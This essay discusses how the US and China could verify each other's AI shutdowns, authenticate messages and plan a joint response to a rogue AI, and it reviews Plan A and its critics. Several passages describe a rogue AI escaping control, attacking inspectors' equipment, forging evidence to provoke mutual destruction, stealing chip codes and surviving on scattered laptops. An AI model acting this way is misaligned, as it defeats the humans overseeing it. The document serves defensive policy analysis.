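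### How one country could check another's shutdown

Verification addresses the fear of acting alone. In the shutdown game, better verification meant that each government needed less confidence in the other before it was willing to act.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries declare their AI chips and admit foreign inspectors, who would count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make advanced chips and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) also lists the amount and location of computing power among the things states can verify now or soon.

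Chips might eventually report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show how far away it could be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers in one millisecond or less must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. But the chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

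Missing chips could prevent a deal that both governments wanted. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that smuggling may leave Beijing unable to say where some of China's chips are. Washington would then suspect Beijing of hiding them.

After a full shutdown, inspectors could confirm that the declared machines had no power, seal the electrical supply and leave cameras behind. A partial shutdown would be much harder to check, because inspectors would need to know what the remaining machines were doing.

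MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one solution. Devices called network taps capture evidence of the work passing through a data centre, and its operators commit to a record of that work. Inspectors choose records at random and check them on computers with no outside connection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that the two sides must agree beforehand on how to investigate a discrepancy, disclosing more at each stage until they can tell whether a technical error or malice caused it.

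Random checks can be efficient. If 1 per cent of a data centre's records were false, 300 random checks would find at least one false record with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If only 0.1 per cent were false, the probability would fall to 26 per cent. The method is therefore better at detecting a large secret training run than a small copy of a rogue AI.

| Method | What it could show | How soon | Weakness against a rogue AI |
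|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are in place and switched off | As soon as governments admit them | Misses undeclared chips |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | Hidden projects and broken promises | Fairly soon | Staff may not know the AI is there |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train a large model together | After minor changes to existing equipment | Each group could still run a copy |
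| Network taps with random checks | What the machines are doing | One to a few years, with serious effort | May miss a small copy |
| Secure devices attached to chips | What each chip is doing | Under two years to design and test one version | The AI may attack the devices |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | After manufacturers make chips more secure | A stolen key allows false answers |

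### What is ready, and what inspectors might miss

Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they examined need years of development, but that countries can often use physical inspections instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme would require special hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both countries had verified.

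Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would initially cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the centre. Monitoring traffic inside the centre is harder because there is far more of it. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that in 2026 the developers had mostly agreed on what a first usable product should do.

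Most of this work aims to catch governments that secretly train a powerful AI. A rogue AI would already be trained and would need only to keep running. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and slow connections to everything else. The groups could run models that answer customers' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. This would help enforce a ban on training, but a rogue AI could still run inside each group. For a joint response, inspectors would have to check which models were running. MIRI's design could address this by allowing only approved models to run.

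The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining chips might be too few for a secret project to overtake the declared ones. But in a country with a million chips, 15,000 would still be missing, and a rogue AI might need far fewer.

A rogue AI could also attack the inspectors' equipment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that attackers can practise in secret on copies of a verification system, then use only the methods that worked. The warning is about human cheats, but an AI with stolen designs and a few servers could do the same. Cameras and human inspectors would be a useful backup because the AI would have to deceive them separately.

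### A pledge to refuse the AI's offers

Even a government that had seen its rival's data centres shut down might worry that the rival would accept the AI's help. The two governments could pledge never to give a rogue AI computing power, money or protection, and to tell each other about any offer it made. As the earlier example showed, such a pledge could work even without complete trust.

Neither the five measures that the Center for American Progress recommended for the September talks nor the four functions of the incident dialogue include such a pledge. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, if an AI escaped or came close to escaping, people would prepare to trade with it instead of treating it as a complete enemy. An AI that expected a reasonable offer might be less inclined to fight but more inclined to escape.

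The two approaches are compatible if governments promise not to make *separate* deals. In January 1942, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China pledged not to sign a separate armistice or peace with their enemies, and all four kept the pledge. Russia had made a similar promise to Britain and France in 1914, but the Bolsheviks abandoned it after they took power. A pledge between Washington and Beijing could also fail if a new leader rejected it or one country expected defeat.

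The pledge would be more credible if governments made it safe to report an offer. An official who had unknowingly rented servers to the AI's front company would need to be able to admit it without ruining their career. Each government could promise not to retaliate over deals that the other reported promptly. They could also promise to share vaccines and other defences, so that the AI would gain less by threatening one country and offering to protect the other.

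They might even test each other with fake offers. Suppose that secretly accepting a real offer is worth 20 to an intelligence agency, but accepting a fake one costs it 10 in embarrassment and lost trust. If a share *t* of the offers is fake, accepting has an expected value of

20(1 − *t*) − 10*t* = 20 − 30*t*.

The agency should refuse once more than two thirds of the offers are fake. But an AI could show that its offer was real by supplying something a rival would never give away, such as software that finds submarines. Fake offers would therefore work best early on, when the AI's requests were small and it had not yet revealed much.

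### Messages that an AI cannot forge

Before officials report an offer or warn of an attack, they need to know that nobody is impersonating the other government. The Center for American Progress proposed an "AI red phone" for sharing urgent concerns in real time. An AI that had broken into the telephone network could block calls or imitate an official's voice, so the line would need equipment the AI could not reach.

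The 1963 US–Soviet hotline is a useful model. Each country made tapes of random characters for encoding its messages and delivered copies through its embassy. If operators use each part of a tape only once and nobody else has a copy, even a computer with unlimited power cannot recover the message, because the encoded text could stand for any message of the same length.

The AI might be able to alter a message in transit even if it couldn't read it. To make changes detectable, the sender could add a check number calculated from the message and another secret key. An AI that changed the message without knowing the key would have to guess the new number. With a well-designed six-digit check, it would guess correctly about once in a million attempts.

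The codes are useless if the AI controls the computer on which an official writes or reads the message. In Clymer's story, the warship obeys a forged order because U3 has the real codes. Governments would be safer keeping the keys on paper and using simple machines with no connection to other networks. They would also need more than one route for messages. The 1963 hotline used a cable through Britain and Scandinavia, with a backup radio link through Tangier. If every electronic route failed, diplomats in Beijing and Washington could carry messages by hand, provided they had the authority to speak and could prove it.

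The codes on a secure line prove only who sent a message. The sender could still be lying, or could be sincerely passing on a warning based on forged intelligence. Routine reporting would help the recipient judge the message, because a government that had honestly reported several embarrassing AI escapes would have earned some trust. But a government might build up such a record in order to abuse it later, so an urgent warning should include something the other side can check for itself.

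### Emergency plans

Even if both governments believe a warning, it will achieve little unless officials know what to do next. A 2025 RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments also had no common way to analyse the risk, and detection depended heavily on AI companies' own tests and monitoring. The study recommends shared definitions, regular exercises, tracking of computing power and protection for employees who raise the alarm, and suggests that governments consider mandatory reporting.

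*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes what should happen after the alarm is raised. The first stage is containment, which stops the AI from operating freely by cutting it off from data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. The second is neutralisation, which removes the AI before people switch everything back on, because hidden copies could otherwise restart the emergency.

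Gruetzemacher divides incidents into three levels of severity. When an AI deliberately resists control, the response to the mildest incidents includes closer monitoring, isolating the affected systems and using other AIs against it. Moderate incidents call for cutting networks, denying the AI computing power and coordinating with other countries. In the most severe, governments shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. Accidental losses of control call instead for automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast.

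A joint plan would also have to set when each country could restart its systems. If Washington switched its systems back on a week before Beijing did, it would gain an economic advantage and might revive the AI for both countries. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics out of his framework, but acknowledges that dealing with an AI established in many countries would require coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

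His other recommendation is to make shutdowns less harmful, for example by securing food and medicine supplies and building backup power. Leaders would then be more willing to order one. Either country could start this work without the other's agreement, and it would then lose less if it had to shut down alone.

RAND has also proposed five lines of effort to keep cooperation with China possible, which Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises. The plan is based on the premise that preserving this option serves American interests. Such preparation could be valuable if leaders suddenly change their minds. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that players in his team's exercises often let the race get out of hand, then agreed to shut everything down after an incident such as an AI escaping, but usually too late.

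### Plan A

The most far-reaching proposal is Plan A, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July. Plan A is a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project recommends this course but puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

In the plan, both countries declare their AI chips and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other can audit. Inspectors at chip factories make sure new chips go to these data centres too. AI companies publish their research and what happens in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private. Other companies and countries can catch up. In the mid-2030s, development pauses once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and these AIs help people work out how to make more powerful ones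 safe.

These measures would also make a joint response easier. Investigators would already know where most of the chips were and could study published records of how each model had behaved. If advanced AI were widely available, a rogue AI would have less to offer a country that had fallen behind.

The drawback is that the world would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so a new race would be faster if the agreement collapsed. Plan A therefore lets each country disable the other's new computing capacity. Under one method, each country's chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. Under the second method, the United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in one such as Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war. Kokotajlo recommends using both.

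The team's exercises offer some support for Plan A. In about ten games, the players informally agreed at the start to try something like it, and the results were much better on average. Roughly two of these games still ended in an AI takeover. In those games, players had limited computing power without making research transparent, and a new administration then resumed the race.

In about four of some 100 exercises, the countries shut down most data centres, but a rogue AI survived by moving between collections of laptops. The United States, China or both also kept a small secret project running. The players ran out of time before the outcome was clear. These games suggest that governments may cooperate after an AI escapes and still fail to eliminate it, although the games' designers also invented the plan.

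### The power to disable a rival's machines

The threat to destroy data centres may not be believable. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. Under the projected figures, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after both countries had destroyed the new capacity. China might well prefer to join the race rather than carry out the threat.

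It would also have little time to decide. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. Under the plan, computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A burst of self-improvement that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

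Kokotajlo replied to similar criticism that this drawback is intentional. He thinks countries should be able to destroy each other's computing power when the danger is extreme, but not over a trade dispute. He accepts that a government might hesitate to act if it thought a dangerous project would probably turn out well. He also now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies and then ask China to match its rules. This might reassure Beijing, since the Chinese state broadcaster had demanded that Washington first prove its rules worked on American companies.

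Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that making data centres deliberately vulnerable would also encourage countries to seize or sabotage them, or to destroy them quickly during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because some weapons would survive a first strike, whereas a government that expected to lose its data centres would have good reason to act first.

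A rogue AI running on unregistered chips might try to cause such a false alarm by forging evidence that one country had broken the agreement. The two governments might then destroy each other's machines. Suppose the AI held 1 per cent of the world's computing power and the governments destroyed nine tenths of the rest. Its share would rise to about 9 per cent, and the governments would have far fewer machines to find it with. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb data centres when they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but nobody would have a chance to recognise a forgery before the bombing began.

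The version with codes is safer, because withholding a code can switch chips off without destroying them. Washington and Beijing could stop each other's new data centres for a week while engineers searched for the AI, then restart them if the alarm was false. But the AI might steal the codes to keep its own machines running, or block the codes to shut down machines that hospitals and power companies needed. Older chips without the switch would also keep running, so inspectors would still have to find those by other means.
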